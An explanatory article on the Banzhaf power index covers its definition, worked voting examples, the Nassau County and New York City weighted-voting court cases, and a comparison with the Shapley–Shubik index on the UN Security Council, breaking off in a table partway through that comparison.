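# The Banzhaf power index: definition, comparison with the Shapley value, and the cost of exact computation

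## Coalitions, marginal contributions and the Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf power index measures how much one participant matters to what a group can achieve. It is the average difference between what a group achieves with the participant and what it achieves without that participant, taken over all the groups the participant could join, with each group counted equally. The index began in the study of voting, where council members or shareholders often hold different numbers of votes and the number of votes is a poor guide to influence. The same calculation works for firms that pool their business, and computer scientists now apply it to the components of machine-learning systems.

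Three people invented the Banzhaf index independently. Lionel Penrose, a British physician and geneticist, published the idea in 1946. The American lawyer John Banzhaf published it in 1965, and the sociologist James Coleman published a slightly different form in 1971. Neither Banzhaf nor Coleman knew of Penrose's paper, and Coleman was apparently unaware of Banzhaf's too, according to Felsenthal and Machover's *Voting Power Measurement* (2004).

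### Three firms and a profit

Cooperative game theory describes a group by its players and a value function. The n players can be voters, states, firms or data points. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty set and the full set. Each player is either in a coalition or not, so there are 2^n coalitions. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, avoid the word "coalition" because in politics it suggests an alliance that has agreed to act together. The mathematical term implies no such agreement. The value function v assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S.

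Suppose three firms could combine their businesses, and v(S) is the profit, in millions, that the firms in S would make together. Alone, firm 1 earns v(1) = 12, while firms 2 and 3 each earn nothing, so v(2) = v(3) = 0. Firms 1 and 2 would earn v(12) = 60 as a pair, firms 1 and 3 would earn v(13) = 36, and firms 2 and 3 would earn v(23) = 24. All three together would earn v(123) = 120, and the empty coalition earns 0.

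The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the change in the coalition's value when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). When firm 1 joins firm 2, profit rises from 0 to 60, so firm 1's marginal contribution is 60. When it joins firms 2 and 3, profit rises from 24 to 120, so its marginal contribution is 96. Each firm has four marginal contributions because the other two firms form four coalitions, including the empty one.

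| Coalition the firm joins | Firm 1 adds | Firm 2 adds | Firm 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm 1 | – | 48 | 24 |
| Firm 2 | 60 | – | 24 |
| Firm 3 | 36 | 24 | – |
| Both other firms | 96 | 84 | 60 |
| Sum | 204 | 156 | 108 |
| **Banzhaf value (sum ÷ 4)** | **51** | **39** | **27** |

The last row holds the Banzhaf values. For a game of any size the formula is:

> Banzhaf value of player i = (1 / 2^(n−1)) × the sum of [v(S with i) − v(S)] over all coalitions S that do not contain i

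The divisor is 2^(n−1) because the other n − 1 players form that many coalitions, so the result is a plain average. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) gives the formula in this form. Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, instead start from the coalitions that contain i and remove i, which gives the same pairs of coalitions and the same number.

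If we know all the values of v, a quicker way to compute a player's Banzhaf value is to take the average value of the coalitions that contain the player and subtract the average value of those that don't. The four coalitions that contain firm 1 earn 12, 60, 36 and 120, an average of 57. The four without it earn 0, 0, 0 and 24, an average of 6. The difference is again 51.

The three values add up to 117, although the three firms together earn 120, because the Banzhaf value lacks efficiency, which requires the values to sum to what the full set of players earns. As Sarpe and colleagues set out, it does have three other desirable properties: a player who never changes anything gets zero, players with interchangeable roles get the same value, and if two games are added together, the values add as well. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which players could join, has all four.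 The Banzhaf values of 51, 39 and 27 can be used without rescaling to measure how much difference each firm makes, but anyone who wants to split the 120 between the firms would have to rescale them or use another rule.

### When a coalition can only win or lose

A proposal either passes or fails, so v(S) is 1 if the members of S can pass it by voting yes together, and 0 if they cannot. Such a game is called a simple game if it meets the usual requirements, which Napel (2017) lists in *Voting Power*: the empty coalition loses, the coalition of all players wins, and a winning coalition still wins when more players join.

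Since v takes only the values 0 and 1, a player's marginal contribution could be −1, 0 or 1. The last requirement rules out −1, because no player can turn a win into a loss by joining. Pitz and Ferraz (2026) prove this lemma in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* and have checked it by computer. The sum in the formula therefore counts the losing coalitions that player i turns into winning ones by joining. Each such coalition is a swing for i, and the absolute Banzhaf index of i is the number of i's swings divided by 2^(n−1). A player with no swings is a dummy and has index 0.

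Some votes don't give a simple game. Sarpe and colleagues study groups of classifiers, programs that each vote on the label for an input such as an image. A coalition of classifiers scores 1 if its majority picks the right label, 0 if it picks the wrong one and 1/2 if two labels tie, since the system then chooses at random. A classifier that votes for the wrong label can lower the score of a coalition it joins. The Banzhaf value is still the average marginal contribution, but it can be negative, and counting swings no longer gives it.

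Most games in the literature on voting power are weighted voting games, written [q; w1, ..., wn]. Each player i has a weight wi, and a coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least the quota q. Player i swings a coalition S exactly when the weight of S is at least q − wi but less than q.

The index can be computed even for games that no weights can describe. Napel gives an example with six players, A to F, in which a coalition wins if it contains A and B, or C and D, or E and F. So AB and CDEF win, while ACE and BDF lose. If weights existed, the first two coalitions would together weigh at least twice the quota, and the last two less than twice the quota. But each pair of coalitions contains every player exactly once, so the two totals would have to be equal. Player A has a swing when B is present and the coalition contains neither both C and D nor both E and F. This is true of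 9 of the 32 coalitions of the other five players, so A's absolute index is 9/32. By symmetry, every other player has the same index.

### Four voters and a quota of six

In the game [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], player A has four votes, B three, C two and D one, and a proposal needs six of the ten votes to pass. Seven of the 16 coalitions win. A player has a swing in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that player, which means that adding the player to the other members turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

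| Winning coalition | Votes | Players with a swing |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 7 | A, B |
| AC | 6 | A, C |
| ABC | 9 | A |
| ABD | 8 | A, B |
| ACD | 7 | A, C |
| BCD | 6 | B, C, D |
| ABCD | 10 | none |

A has 5 swings, B and C have 3 each, and D has 1. The coalition ABC, with nine votes, still wins if either B or C leaves but loses if A leaves, so only A has a swing there. The full coalition still wins if any one player leaves, so it adds no swings.

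We can check the first count with a formula that Matsui and Matsui give in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*. A player's number of swings equals the number of winning coalitions that include the player minus the number that don't. A belongs to six of the seven winning coalitions, so it has 6 − 1 = 5 swings. D belongs to four, so it has 4 − 3 = 1.

For each player, the other three can form 2^3 = 8 coalitions, so a player's absolute Banzhaf index is their number of swings divided by 8. The normalized Banzhaf index divides each player's swings by the total for all players, here 12, to give that player's share.

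| | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Swings | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Absolute index | 5/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 12/8 |
| Normalized index | 5/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1 |

B has three votes and C has two, but they have the same power. B's third vote makes no difference because B and C can turn the same coalitions of A and D into winning ones. Either reaches the six votes needed to win by joining A, but neither does by joining D alone. A's advantage over D, by contrast, is larger in power than in votes, since A has four times D's votes and five times its swings.

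Much larger gaps are possible. Napel opens with three shareholders who hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them win and none wins alone, so each, including the smallest, has 2 swings out of a possible 4 and an absolute index of 1/2. Matsui and Matsui construct a family of games in which one player has weight 1, every other player has weight 10, and the quota is just above half the total. With three players, [11; 10, 10, 1], the light player is as powerful as the heavy ones, since again any two win. Adding another heavy player gives [16; 10, 10, 10, 1]. Two heavy players then win, but a heavy and a light one lose, so the light player is a dummy even though its weight is unchanged. The power that a given weight confers depends on the quota and on which totals the other weights can reach.

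### The chance of deciding the outcome

The absolute index can also be read as a probability. Suppose every player except A tosses a fair coin and joins the coalition on heads. B, C and D can then form eight coalitions, each with probability 1/8, and these hold 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 votes. A's four votes change the outcome whenever the others hold at least two votes and fewer than six, which happens in five of the eight cases. So A decides the outcome with probability 5/8, which is A's absolute index. D's single vote changes the outcome only if the others hold exactly five votes. This happens when B and C toss heads and A tosses tails, which has probability 1/8.

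Describing votes as independent fair coin tosses does not change the calculation, because the tosses make all coalitions equally likely and a plain average already treats them that way. Banzhaf was slow to accept this. His 1965 article, as Felsenthal and Machover point out, expressly made no assumption about which voting combinations were more probable, which left him without a reason for counting them equally. In *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968), he gave a reason. Since "no one can say which voting combinations will occur most often", an assessment of the rules should treat all combinations alike. He added that the result describes the power built into a voting system. In this sense, a Republican in a solidly Democratic state has the same voting power as any other voter there.

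Assigning other probabilities to the coalitions would produce other indices. Pitz and Ferraz write the Banzhaf value as an expected marginal contribution in which each coalition has probability 1/2^(n−1), and then give more probability to coalitions whose members are politically close.

Penrose derived the index by asking how often a voter ends up on the winning side. If all four players vote by coin toss, there are 16 equally likely divisions into yes and no. A votes yes and the proposal passes in six of them, and A votes no and it fails in seven, so A is on the winning side with probability 13/16. D's probability is 9/16. Even a dummy would be on the winning side half the time by luck. Subtracting that half leaves 5/16 for A and 1/16 for D, and doubling these gives their absolute indices, 5/8 and 1/8. In every simple game, a player's probability of being on the winning side is 1/2 plus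 half the player's absolute index.

Felsenthal and Machover also express it as a price. If you gain £1 million when a proposal passes, lose £1 million when it fails, and know nothing about how the four players will vote, you lose £125,000 on average, because the proposal passes in 7 of the 16 divisions. If you could buy A's votes and cast them in favour, it would pass in 6 of the 8 remaining divisions, and you would gain £500,000 on average. A's votes are therefore worth the difference, £625,000, or 5/8 of £1 million.

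Adding the indices can be misleading because they are probabilities of events that can happen together. The absolute indices of A, B and C sum to 11/8, which cannot be a probability because it exceeds 1. Those of B, C and D sum to 7/8, but if these three committed to voting as a bloc, they would hold six votes and decide every proposal, so the bloc's index would be 1. The commitment changes the game because their coin tosses are no longer independent.

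### One count, several denominators

A reader who looks up the Banzhaf index in several places will find different numbers for the same player. The count of swings is rarely in dispute. Authors differ in what they divide it by, and A's five swings appear in at least these forms:

| A's swings set against | Figure for A | Where this convention appears |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | "Raw" index in Matsui and Matsui |
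| 2^n = 16, all coalitions | 5/16 | Penrose's 1946 paper |
| 2^(n−1) = 8, coalitions of the others | 5/8 | Napel; Matsui and Matsui |
| 12, the swings of all players | 5/12 | Normalized index |
| 7, the winning coalitions | 5/7 | Coleman, power to prevent action |
| 9, the losing coalitions | 5/9 | Coleman, power to initiate action |

Penrose first defined power as the excess over one half in the chance of getting one's way, which gives A 5/16. In a 1952 book he doubled the measure, giving 5/8. Banzhaf's 1968 definition takes the fraction of all voting combinations in which a voter can alter the outcome by changing sides. A can do so in 10 of the 16, five times by switching from no to yes and five times by switching from yes to no, which again gives 5/8. A denominator of 2^n therefore does not always mean the smaller figure, because the numerator may count switches in both directions. Coleman's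 *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), the earlier version of his 1971 publication, introduced the split between preventing and initiating action. The power to prevent is how often a player is critical among the cases where a proposal passes, and the power to initiate is how often the player is critical among those where it fails.

Sources use the name "Banzhaf index" for different quantities. Matsui and Matsui use it for the 5/8, while Felsenthal and Machover reserve it for the 5/12 and credit the 5/8 to Penrose. *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index* (2018) also divides a player's swings by the total for all players. From here on, *absolute Banzhaf index* means a player's swings divided by 2^(n−1), *normalized Banzhaf index* means a player's swings divided by the total for all players, and *Banzhaf value* means a player's average marginal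 contribution when v can take any numerical value.

The choice between the absolute and normalized indices matters most when a voting rule changes. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) acknowledges that only the absolute index has a clear interpretation as a probability, but finds the normalized one convenient for comparing games with different numbers of players. Felsenthal and Machover warn against such comparisons, and a small example of theirs shows why. Under [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], the first three voters must all agree and the fourth is a dummy. The first voter has a swing in 2 of 8 coalitions, which gives an absolute index of 1/4 and a normalized index of 1/3. If the fourth voter also gets a vote, the rule becomes [3; 1, 1, 1, 1] and any three of the four suffice. The first voter then has a swing in 3 of 8 coalitions, so the absolute index rises to 3/8, but the normalized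 index falls to 1/4. The first voter decides the outcome more often but has a smaller share of the swings, because the total number of swings has doubled from 6 to 12.

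## Nassau County's Board of Supervisors, six players

Six supervisors with unequal votes governed Nassau County, on Long Island, New York, until the 1990s. The Town of Hempstead elected two of them, and the towns of Oyster Bay and North Hempstead and the cities of Long Beach and Glen Cove elected one each. Under the old rule, in force from 1939, supervisors had one vote for every 10,000 inhabitants they represented, ignoring fractions, but no town's supervisors could cast more than half of the total (Justice Mario Pittoni, *Franklin v. Krause*, New York Supreme Court, 1972).

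John Banzhaf examined such boards in his 1965 article "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work", in the *Rutgers Law Review*. The US Supreme Court had just established the principle of "one person, one vote" for state legislatures and congressional districts, and several New York counties hoped to satisfy it by weighting their supervisors' votes instead of drawing new districts. Banzhaf objected that a member's votes could be proportional to population while the member's power was not. Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*, a textbook's reading list, credits the article with defining the index and using it against Nassau's system. Felsenthal and Machover point out that the article did not define the index. It contains only the count of voting combinations in which a member can change the outcome, not the absolute or normalized index.

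### Three members with all the swings

Textbooks usually give the Nassau board as [16; 9, 9, 7, 3, 1, 1]. In order, the players are Hempstead's two supervisors (A and B) and the supervisors of North Hempstead (C), Oyster Bay (D), Glen Cove (E) and Long Beach (F). There are 30 votes, so 16 is a bare majority. Of the 64 coalitions, 32 win.

| Large members present | Their votes | Winning coalitions | Swings |
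|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 18 | AB, ABD, ABE, ABF, ABDE, ABDF, ABEF, ABDEF | 8 for A, 8 for B |
| A and C | 16 | AC, ACD, ACE, ACF, ACDE, ACDF, ACEF, ACDEF | 8 for A, 8 for C |
| B and C | 16 | BC, BCD, BCE, BCF, BCDE, BCDF, BCEF, BCDEF | 8 for B, 8 for C |
| A, B and C | 25 | ABC, ABCD, ABCE, ABCF, ABCDE, ABCDF, ABCEF, ABCDEF | none |

Any two of A, B and C have at least 16 votes and win. One of them with all three small members has at most 9 + 5 = 14 votes and loses. The small members, Oyster Bay, Glen Cove and Long Beach, therefore never change the outcome and are dummies. A has a swing whenever exactly one of B and C is present, whatever D, E and F do, which makes 2 × 8 = 16 swings. B and C have 16 each for the same reason, so the total is 48. Each large member has an absolute index of 16/32, or 1/2, and a normalized index of 16/48, or 1/3.

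By 1964 the county had grown, and the weights usually given for that year are [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2]. Oyster Bay, now with 28 votes, had overtaken North Hempstead, with 21. Any two of the three largest members have at least 59 votes and win, while one of them with all three others has at most 31 + 25 = 56 and loses. There are still 32 winning coalitions and 48 swings, distributed as before except that Oyster Bay and North Hempstead have changed places. North Hempstead's supervisor had become a dummy even though the town's votes had tripled, to 18 per cent of the total.

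### The disputed quota

The quotas of 16 and 58 are probably wrong. They are majorities of 30 and 115, the total votes that the supervisors could actually cast. With those totals, Hempstead's two supervisors would hold 60 per cent of the earlier 30 votes and 54 per cent of the 115 in 1964, more than the 50 per cent that the county charter allowed them.

According to another account, the county worked out the majority before it applied the cap. Hempstead's population initially entitled it to 24 votes out of a total of 36. The cap cut Hempstead to 18, nobody cast the other six votes, and a proposal still needed 19 to pass. Court records suggest the county did the same with the later weights. In *Franklin v. Mandeville* (1970), the judges of the New York Court of Appeals gave Hempstead's share of the vote as 49.6 per cent. That is 62 votes out of 125, not 115, and a majority of 125 is 63. They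 also wrote that the charter barred Hempstead's supervisors from exercising a majority, but with a quota of 58 those two could have passed any proposal by themselves.

The change of quota removes every dummy:

| Member | Earlier votes | Swings at 16 | Swings at 19 | 1964 votes | Swings at 58 | Swings at 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead, first | 9 | 16 | 15 | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Hempstead, second | 9 | 16 | 15 | 31 | 16 | 15 |
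| North Hempstead | 7 | 16 | 9 | 21 | 0 | 7 |
| Oyster Bay | 3 | 0 | 9 | 28 | 16 | 11 |
| Glen Cove | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Long Beach | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 48 | 50 | 115 | 48 | 54 |

With a quota of 63 votes, Hempstead's two supervisors together are one vote short, and either small city can make up the difference. The well-known count is correct for the rule given in textbooks, but Nassau's board probably never had a dummy, meaning a member whose vote can never change the outcome.

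Other institutions have also had a member whose vote could never change the outcome. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (De Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) cites the first Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, formed in 1958. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each and Luxembourg one, and a resolution needed 12. Luxembourg could change the outcome only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

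### New York requires a computer analysis

Two years after Banzhaf's article, the New York Court of Appeals adopted his argument in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967). Washington and Saratoga Counties had given each town one vote, although the towns in Washington County ranged from 426 inhabitants to 11,012. Both boards proposed weighted votes instead, with one vote for every 279 people in Washington County and one for every 600 in Saratoga. The court rejected both plans because neither board had shown that its weights gave each town the right amount of power.

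Chief Judge Stanley Fuld took his test from Banzhaf, judging a legislator's power by the ability to affect the result by voting rather than by the number of votes held. In his examples, a legislator who represents 60 per cent of the people and casts 60 per cent of the votes has all the power under majority rule, while another who represents 5 per cent may never be able to cast a decisive vote. Ideally, Fuld wrote, members' chances of casting the decisive vote should be in the same ratio as the populations they represent. In the terms used here, each member's normalized index should equal the member's share of the population.

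Fuld deliberately excluded personal influence from the test. He found nothing unconstitutional in some legislators swaying their colleagues through expertise, wealth or reputation. How a plan had worked in practice could not settle whether it was valid, because the test concerned only the power "which each legislator possesses in theory". Boards that wanted weighted voting would have to produce computer analyses at their own expense. Fuld also worried that such cases would draw judges into a "mathematical quagmire".

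Judge Charles Breitel dissented, mainly because he thought the challengers should have to prove that the plans were unfair, and nobody had done so. He also considered the alternatives worse, because equal districts would either make the board too large to deliberate or merge small towns with bigger neighbours that would outvote them.

The judges in *Franklin v. Mandeville* struck down Nassau's old rule without using the index, based only on Hempstead having 57.12 per cent of the people but 49.6 per cent of the vote. They told the county to produce a valid plan after the 1970 census. According to *Franklin v. Krause*, the New York Court of Appeals' 1973 decision on the appeal from Pittoni's ruling, a computer analyst then reviewed over 2,000 combinations of votes and gave 100 possibilities to the board's attorney, who forwarded about half a dozen.

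The board chose [71; 35, 35, 32, 23, 3, 2], which came from a computer search. The challengers called this a "warmed over version" of the old plan. For ordinary majority votes, they were right if the real quota under the 1964 weights was 63, because the two plans then have exactly the same winning coalitions. The swings are again 15, 15, 11, 7, 3 and 3.

Pittoni struck the plan down. Hempstead, with 56 per cent of the population, still could not pass a proposal alone, and Glen Cove had over three times its proportionate share of power. He also quoted an earlier judge who had objected to weighted voting on practical grounds, asking whether a legislator with nine times another's votes also gets to make nine times as many speeches and has nine times the power on a committee.

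The Court of Appeals reversed him. It compared each municipality's percentage of power with its percentage of population. The largest shortfall in power was North Hempstead's, at 3.5 points, and the largest excess was Glen Cove's, at 3.8 points. The judges considered this range of 7.3 points tolerable because the only way to let Hempstead's majority prevail was to give it all the power. The US Supreme Court dismissed a further appeal in 1974 without a full opinion. In 1984, a federal appeals court relied on that dismissal to reject another challenge, in *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors*.

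### The US Supreme Court rejects the index

The Supreme Court dealt with the index at length in *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989). The Board of Estimate controlled New York City's contracts and zoning and shared control of its budget. The mayor and two other citywide officials had two votes each, and the five borough presidents had one each, although Brooklyn had more than six times as many people as Staten Island. The lower courts used the usual method, which compares the number of people per representative, and found a total deviation from equality of 132.9 per cent. The city offered the Banzhaf index as a better measure, under which the deviation was 30.8 per cent.

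The first stage of the city's two-stage calculation found 552 swings for all eight members of the board, counting changes both from no to yes and from yes to no. Each borough president had 48 (8.7 per cent) and each citywide official had 104 (18.8 per cent). These percentages are shares of the total, so they are normalized indices. Justice Byron White described the 552 as "possible voting combinations" in which a member could affect the outcome, but eight members can vote in only 2^8 = 256 ways.

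The city then divided each official's power by the square root of the population that elected the official, because under coin-flip voting one citizen's chance of deciding an election shrinks with the square root of the electorate. It then added up each citizen's power through a borough president and three citywide officials. Brooklyn has more than six times Staten Island's population, but taking the square root reduces the difference to about 2.5 times, and including the citywide officials, whom every citizen helps to elect, narrows it further. By this measure, a Staten Island voter has about 26 per cent more power than the ideal and a Brooklyn voter about 5 per cent less.

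White rejected this because the method ignores relevant facts at both stages. At the elections, it ignores partisanship, race and voting habits. On the board, it measures each member's theoretical power and ignores how members conduct their business from day to day. The Court had already called the method theoretical and unrealistic in *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971), a case about legislative districts in Indiana. White added that the right to vote is valuable in itself, and that people who elect one representative are worse off than an equal number in a neighboring district who elect two, whatever their chances of deciding an outcome.

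The Court used a method that counted the citywide members as well as the borough presidents. It found a deviation of 78 per cent and held the board's structure unconstitutional. Justice Harry Blackmun thought that even the 30.8 per cent deviation given by the index was too large.

Fuld and White agreed that the index leaves out how legislators really behave. Fuld considered this a merit because he wanted to judge the rules, not the people working under them. White considered it a defect but did not propose a more realistic index. He admitted that requiring equal districts might be "itself imperfect" and said that it does not compare the districts' power over legislation. His objection that coin-flip voting is unrealistic also has a statistical version, which the US Electoral College illustrates better than a board of eight.

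### Nassau gives up weighted voting

In *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993), eight Nassau voters relied on *Morris* to challenge their county's system, and Judge Arthur Spatt of the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York ruled for them. The voting weights dated from 1982. An ordinary proposal needed 65 of the 108 votes, and some matters needed 72. The last column of the table shows what happens when 65 votes are required and Hempstead's two supervisors always vote together.

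| Member | Population (%) | Votes | Swings at 65 | Swings at 72 | Swings at 65, Hempstead as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead, presiding | 27.96 | 30 | 15 | 13 | 14 for the bloc |
| Hempstead, second | 27.96 | 28 | 13 | 11 | (in the bloc) |
| Oyster Bay | 23.12 | 22 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| North Hempstead | 16.53 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Long Beach | 2.58 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Glen Cove | 1.86 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
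| Total | 100 | 108 | 52 | 46 | 20 |

The plaintiffs' expert, a politics professor at New York University, pointed out that Long Beach had only one more vote than Glen Cove but three times as many swings. He also noted that when 72 votes were required, Oyster Bay's seven extra votes gave it no advantage over North Hempstead. The county replied, correctly, that no municipality's share of power differed from its share of population by more than 3.19 percentage points. But that largest difference was for Long Beach, which had 5.77 per cent of the power, more than double its share of the population.

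The plaintiffs also said that Hempstead's supervisors voted as a partisan bloc most or all of the time, and cited Banzhaf's remark that the town's power was therefore not the sum of its supervisors' powers. When 65 votes are needed to pass a measure, adding the supervisors' separate swings gives Hempstead 28 of 52, or 54 per cent. As a bloc, Hempstead has 14 of 20 swings, or 70 per cent. Glen Cove becomes a dummy, because its only swing required Hempstead's presiding supervisor to vote yes and the town's other supervisor to vote no.

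The county argued that *Morris* had rejected the index only as a measure of inequality between districts, whereas Nassau used it to set weights. It also argued that how supervisors actually voted was irrelevant to whether they had been given the right number of votes. Spatt called the distinction artificial. He calculated a deviation of 156.44 per cent from equal population by treating the six supervisors as if each had one vote, so the figure does not measure how well the weights worked.

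Spatt's other reasons were stronger. If 55 votes were enough, Hempstead could decide everything with its 58, and if 65 were necessary, a town with most of the county's people could never win alone. He also found the system "completely incomprehensible to most citizens". Banzhaf had written to the court in 1991 that neither side fully understood the technique and that Nassau had misapplied it. He thought that even a correct application would have shown the distribution of power to be unconstitutional.

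Nassau now elects its legislators from districts, and voters have challenged the district map in the New York courts. The plaintiffs in *Coads v Nassau County* claim that the 2023 map favours the Republican Party.

### Counties that still use the index

*Jackson* ended weighted voting only in Nassau. Other New York counties still follow *Iannucci*, and those that use towns as districts set their supervisors' weights by Banzhaf power, as de Raaij and colleagues report. To set Livingston County's weights from 2020 populations, a consultant tested about a thousand combinations with a Python program, according to CGR's *Livingston County Weighted Voting*.

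Ontario County commissioned one of de Raaij's co-authors to find voting weights for its 21 supervisors. The Town of Victor has 14.1 per cent of the population, little more than the next largest town's 12.6 per cent. For proposals that need three-quarters of the votes, the calculation assigned Victor 26.5 per cent of the votes to give it about 14 per cent of the power. Victor would therefore have a veto, since anyone with more than a quarter of the votes can block such a proposal.

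This happens because the index treats each vote as a coin toss. If all supervisors vote yes with probability 1/2, the yes votes usually come to about half the total and rarely get near three-quarters, so a veto seldom decides the outcome and adds little to Victor's index. De Raaij and colleagues propose assuming that supervisors vote yes with a probability equal to the quota, here 3/4, so that close votes become common. They cite Banzhaf's 1965 remark that a legislator's power is tested only when the others "are closely divided". In their experiments with New York counties, the change brings the weights much closer to the populations. An undeserved veto is still possible, but the remaining examples depend on carefully chosen populations that a real county is unlikely to have.

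## The UN Security Council and the comparison with the Shapley value

For Ontario County, de Raaij and colleagues assumed that a yes vote was more likely than a no vote, instead of equally likely. The probability of a yes vote also distinguishes the Banzhaf index from its main alternative, the Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The Banzhaf index fixes that probability at 1/2, while the Shapley value averages over all probabilities from 0 to 1. The two indices often give similar results, as they do for the US states in the Electoral College. On the UN Security Council, however, a permanent member has about ten times the power of a non-permanent member by the Banzhaf index and about a hundred times by the Shapley value.

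### Joining one at a time

The Shapley value is a player's average marginal contribution when the players join one at a time and every order is equally likely. The three firms from the first example can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Firm 1 adds | Firm 2 adds | Firm 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 12 | 84 | 24 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 96 | 0 | 24 |
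| 3, 1, 2 | 36 | 84 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| Sum | 312 | 240 | 168 |
| **Shapley value (sum ÷ 6)** | **52** | **40** | **28** |
| Banzhaf value | 51 | 39 | 27 |

In the order 2, 3, 1, for example, firm 2 earns nothing alone, firm 3 raises the profit to 24 and firm 1 raises it to 120. The contributions in every order add up to 120, so the Shapley values do too, while the Banzhaf values add up to 117.

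Listing the orders is unnecessary, because many of them give player i the same marginal contribution. Player i joins a coalition S of s players whenever those s players come first, in any of s! orders, and the other n − s − 1 players come last, in any of (n − s − 1)! orders. This gives the usual formula:

> Shapley value of player i = the sum of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)] over all coalitions S that do not contain i, where s is the size of S

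With three firms, the Shapley weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single firm and 1/3 for a pair. Firm 1's Shapley value is therefore 12/3 + (60 + 36)/6 + 96/3 = 52. The Banzhaf value gives each of the four coalitions a weight of 1/4. In general, the Shapley weights give every coalition size the same total, 1/n, and divide it equally among the coalitions of that size. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, so the middle sizes get the most total weight because they contain the most coalitions.

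In a simple game, the Shapley value is the chance that a player is pivotal, turning a losing coalition into a winning one, when players join in random order. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed it as a measure of voting power in 1954, and it is called the Shapley–Shubik index. Each order has exactly one pivotal player, so the indices always add up to 1. In the game [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], they are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12, the same as the normalized Banzhaf indices. They match because all 12 swings involve joining a coalition of one or two players, and both sizes have a Shapley weight of 1/12. The two indices can differ only when swings occur at coalition sizes with different weights.

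### Five vetoes and ten other seats

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten rotating ones. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a decision on anything except procedure needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members. In *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*, Felsenthal and Machover (2014) count the swings under this rule as written.

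A winning coalition contains the five permanent members and at least four of the ten rotating members. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten, 252 ways to choose five, and 210, 120, 45, 10 and 1 ways to choose six to ten, which makes 848 winning coalitions. Each of them loses if any permanent member leaves, so every permanent member has 848 swings. A rotating member has a swing only when it joins the five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine, and there are 84 such coalitions.

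The same rule can be written as the weighted voting game [39; 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, ..., 1], with ten ones. Suppose each rotating member has one vote and each permanent member has x votes. Four permanent members and all ten others must fall short of the quota q, so 4x + 10 < q. Five permanent members and four others must reach it, so 5x + 4 ≥ q. These inequalities require x > 6, and x = 7 allows a quota of 39.

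For the Shapley–Shubik index, a rotating member is pivotal only if it arrives ninth, after the five permanent members and three other rotating members. There are 84 such coalitions of eight, each with weight 8!6!/15! = 1/45,045, so the member's index is 84/45,045, or about 0.0019. The ten rotating members together have less than 0.019, and the permanent members share the rest equally.

| | Permanent member | Rotating member | Ratio |
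|---|---|---|---|
| Swings | 848 | 84 | 10.1 |
| Absolute Banzhaf index | 0.0518 | 0.0051 | 10.1 |
| Normalized Banzhaf index | 0.1669 | 0.0165 | 10.1 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.1963 | 0.0019 | 105 |

Other indices give different ratios. The Deegan–Packel index considers only winning coalitions that would lose if any member left, and splits the credit for each equally among its members. On the Security Council, these coalitions have exactly nine members. Each permanent member belongs to all of them and each rotating member to 40 per cent, so the ratio is 2.5 to 1. Abe (2026) points out in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* that critics of a voting rule can choose an index that makes power look concentrated, and its supporters can choose one that makes it look dispersed.

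The Council's only enlargement made it more equal by the Banzhaf index but less equal by the Shapley–Shubik index. Until August 1965 the Council had six rotating members and required seven votes. A permanent member then had 57 swings and a rotating member 5, a ratio of 11.4, which the enlargement reduced to 10.1. The ratio of a permanent member's Shapley–Shubik index to a rotating member's rose from 91 to 105.

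All these figures assume that a permanent member who abstains blocks the proposal. In practice, the Council has not treated an explicit abstention as a veto since 1946, nor an absence since 1950. Felsenthal and Machover therefore also let each permanent member vote yes, vote no or abstain, with probability 1/3 each, and count a swing when one step down in support defeats a proposal. The chance of a swing is then 0.078 for a permanent member and 0.024 for a rotating one, a ratio of only about 3 to 1. They call the equal probabilities debatable, and the result depends on them, since a permanent member that never abstained would be in the same position as under the written rule. Still, the Council's treatment of abstentions greatly affects the result even when the index stays the same.

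### Why the ratios differ

A permanent member has a swing when it joins a coalition of the other four permanent members and at least four rotating members. The table groups the member's 848 swings by the number of rotating members in the coalition.

| Rotating members present | Swings | Share of Banzhaf index (%) | Shapley weight per swing | Share of Shapley–Shubik index (%) |
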